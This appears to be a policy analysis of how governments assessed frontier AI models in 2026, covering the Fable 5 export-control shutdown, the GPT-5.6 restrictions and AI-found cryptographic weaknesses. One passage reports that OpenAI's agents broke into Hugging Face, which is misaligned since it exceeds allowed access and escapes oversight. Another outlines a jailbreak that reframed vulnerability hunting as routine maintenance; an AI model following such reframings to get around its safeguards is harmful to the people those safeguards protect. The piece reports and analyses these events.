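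The international network of institutes mostly exchanges methods. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. Such exercises help a new institute avoid beginners' mistakes and can show whether two teams get the same answer, but members don't learn from them what an unreleased model can do. The United States and Britain have worked together more closely, and published joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024.

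The secret American framework could affect this cooperation. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is not known whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. It evidently hasn't ended AISI's access altogether, because on 1 December 2026, four months after officials finished the framework, AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards off. If American officials restricted early access for foreign testers, other countries would lose much of what they now learn from Britain's public reports.

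## Where the routes agreed and disagreed in 2026

When test results are secret, outsiders can seldom tell whether officials had good evidence for acting on a model's abilities, but three episodes from 2026 left enough of a public record to attempt a judgment. In June, American officials forced Anthropic to withdraw one model and asked OpenAI to hold back another. In December, they urged operators of sensitive networks to replace their cryptography sooner, after AI models had found weaknesses in methods now in use.

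### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that spot requests about subjects such as hacking and send them to a weaker model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method that makes a model behave as though it had no safeguards, and had not found one. It added that Britain's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

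Anthropic says the US government also tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls. Both accounts could be true if nobody told Anthropic about the NSA's objections.

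Events then moved quickly:

- **11 June:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had already told the company. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.
- **12 June:** At about 1 pm, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both versions. At 5:21 pm, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone by about 10 pm.
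- **14 June:** Anthropic's engineers were in Washington for talks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's case, according to the Miami Herald.
- **26 June:** Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Amazon's report showed

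Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She explains in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used programs with known flaws and others they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems when they asked directly, but did some of the same work when they presented it as routine maintenance. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work that any useful model must be able to do.

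Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and the paper reports that every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write such code too. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing in these cases that they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

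However, the comparison doesn't settle how dangerous the jailbreak was. If weaker models could find these flaws, finding them doesn't show whether the jailbreak also unlocked the skills that set Mythos 5 apart. A better test would check whether Fable 5, with the jailbreak, could exploit flaws that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no such abilities, but neither the company nor the government appears to have published a test like this.

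Moussouris says the other signatories of the open letter hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is weaker evidence than its 80 signatures suggest. Those signatories could say what defenders need from a model, but not what Amazon had found.

### Did a government test support the decision?

Officials say the government did its own assessment, but the public record doesn't show that anyone tested the jailbreak before the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

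In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer doesn't establish what CAISI had tested by 12 June.

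An unnamed official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. Those tests could have taken place on the night of 11 June or the following week. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the 90-minute deadline. Testers could have reproduced a simple jailbreak in that time, but they couldn't have done the thorough testing that takes AISI several weeks.

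The government did have alarming evidence about the underlying model. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Defense One (2026). The account is second-hand and omits what access the model had at the start. It helps explain why officials worried about any gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but it isn't evidence that Amazon had found a serious one.

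Officials may also have had reasons that no test of Fable 5 could confirm or refute. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

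The legal route also let the Commerce Department act without showing its evidence to anyone else. Kessler said such a letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers, a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about products that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

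Neither power clearly covers a chatbot that people use over the internet. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such use. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to the department asking it to explain its authority and its method of evaluating models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

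### How Fable 5 came back

In response to the government's intervention, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers, which makes the product somewhat less useful.

Accounts differ on what government testers thought of the safeguards. The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and pushed for more. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the old safeguards were strong in general but still had this gap. But CAISI's findings aren't public, so outsiders know its view only through an anonymous official and the company whose model it tested.

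The shutdown may also have limited what the government could learn. Defense One reported that the shutdown could disrupt some of the NSA's work with Anthropic's models, while officials were testing whether such models could find weaknesses in government systems.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The next day, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government had lifted the restrictions by 8 July. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, according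 to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

OpenAI supplied most of the public evidence. It said the strongest version, Sol, was below the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but didn't produce a working one. OpenAI also said it had spent 700,000 chip-hours attacking its own system to find weaknesses, and planned two more weeks of testing by people (Fortune, 2026). At $2.50 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $1.75 million, more than a sixth of CAISI's annual budget.

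A source told Axios that CAISI did the government's testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The wider release suggests that CAISI found nothing serious enough to stop it. But CAISI's results are not public, and officials had asked for the limits before the testing was complete, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests affected the decision or how long the delay needed to be. The government also didn't explain how it chose the first customers. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the government approved them case by case and wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile users got the model.

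OpenAI cooperated but said a staggered release was not its preferred way to launch a model. It called the arrangement a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It pointed out that officials had not yet finished the standards promised in the June executive order.

Later evidence partly supports OpenAI's assessment of Sol. The model never solved AISI's hardest range, which OpenAI's newer models later solved. The support is only partial because a simulated network is a different test from a browser.

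Officials had spent weeks considering what customers might do with GPT-5.6, but the testing before release did not cover what was happening inside OpenAI. The company's agents broke into Hugging Face around the time of the July release, and OpenAI didn't yet know what they were doing.

### Is this licensing?

The day after the Fable 5 shutdown, a person familiar with the decision told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." The description fits in several ways. Lutnick's letter required a licence. An administration official said any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Two weeks later, OpenAI let the government approve its first customers, although no law obliged it to.

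Officials have also made clear that they could use export controls again. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw the letter that lifted the controls on Anthropic. In it, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, including one to tell the government about malicious activity.

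The administration says it dealt with a specific danger after a company refused to. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined (Tom's Hardware). An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos. The June executive order rules out a mandatory licence, and Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". On this view, OpenAI chose to accept a request.

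OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products in a day. The approvals also continued after the emergency ended. The government's index of withheld records shows that in September officials were still telling developers which partners they had cleared. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of how the most capable models reached their first users that summer, even if it isn't the legal term.

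A licensing system would normally have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. In its reply to the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

The threat of a shutdown also changes what officials learn. Firms that expect to need approval have a reason to show officials more before release, and Anthropic has promised earlier access, staff to help the testers, and computing power for government research. But a company that has seen a product taken off the market over one jailbreak may be less eager to report the next, while its competitors have more reason to report it. Officials could learn a lot from such tips but would need to test them before acting, because a competitor gains from a shutdown whether or not the flaw is serious.

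### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect internet traffic. They had told the US government first. The companies did not name the methods or explain the attacks. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, which should resist attack by quantum computers, were unaffected. Both plan to finish their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

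The NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks, on 2 December, to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency, too, saw no immediate threat.

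The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). In a joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

The firms and both governments therefore agree that the weaknesses are real. Outsiders still can't tell how much easier an attack has become, whether the two companies found the same weakness, or how much human researchers helped. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the work does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

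### Anthropic's published lattice results

In the same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published a separate set of four papers based on an internal Claude model's work on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The newer American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on these problems. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, which runs in quasi-polynomial time.

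A mathematical advance can make an attack much faster and still leave it too slow to break a working system. As an illustration, suppose the best known attack on a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, and a new quasi-polynomial attack takes n raised to the power log₂ n. If n is 1,024, the number of steps falls from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰, which is still far too many to carry out. An attack that took n³ steps would need only 2³⁰, or about a billion, which a laptop can do in seconds.

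Outside experts could study these papers because Anthropic had published them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the newer standards. On 3 December, the *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) said that NIST had assessed the work and remained confident in its standards.

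### Why a proof is easier to check than a model

Experts can check a mathematical finding conclusively because all the evidence is in the argument. Each step of a proof either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't, regardless of who found the proof, how many attempts failed first, or what the finder stood to gain. Anthropic's lattice proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

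Some attacks are even easier to check. The security of RSA depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. Finding the factors of 3,233 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to confirm the answer. To test a practical attack on an encryption system, officials could encrypt a new secret message and see whether the attacker could read it.

This is why Britain's confirmation can count as evidence even though the information came from the Americans. A second mathematician who checks a proof can read the whole argument and so find an error that the first missed, unlike a second institute that reuses the first one's faulty tasks.

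Failed tests can't settle a claim about the limits of a model's capability, because the claim also covers attempts that nobody has made yet. The dispute over Fable 5 was even harder to settle. Anthropic would have had to rule out every serious jailbreak to show that the model's safeguards were good enough, while officials would have had to show that one minor jailbreak meant a serious one was likely.

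Even with a perfect proof, people must judge whether the theorem describes the system in use. The claim that there is "no immediate threat" also depends on what attackers know and what resources they have. The finding gives little indication of what else the models could discover, or when other developers' models will catch up. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

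The table compares what each route contributed to the three government decisions. It leaves out the lattice papers.

| Route | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own report | Strong safeguards, minor jailbreak | Below OpenAI's "critical" cyber level | Real weaknesses, no immediate threat |
| Surveys and compulsory questions | No known role | No known role | No known role |
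| Consortia and partners | Amazon, a Glasswing partner, reported the jailbreak | About 20 approved companies had early use | No known role |
| Exchanges of people | Anthropic engineers went to Washington | OpenAI staff went to Washington | No known role |
| Government testing or review | AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak; timing of US tests of the reported jailbreak unclear | CAISI tested the model; results unpublished | Britain confirmed the discovery |
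| Computing power | No known role | No known role | No known role |
| Did the sources agree? | No, they disputed how serious the jailbreak was | Apparently, on wider release | Yes, on whether the weaknesses are real |
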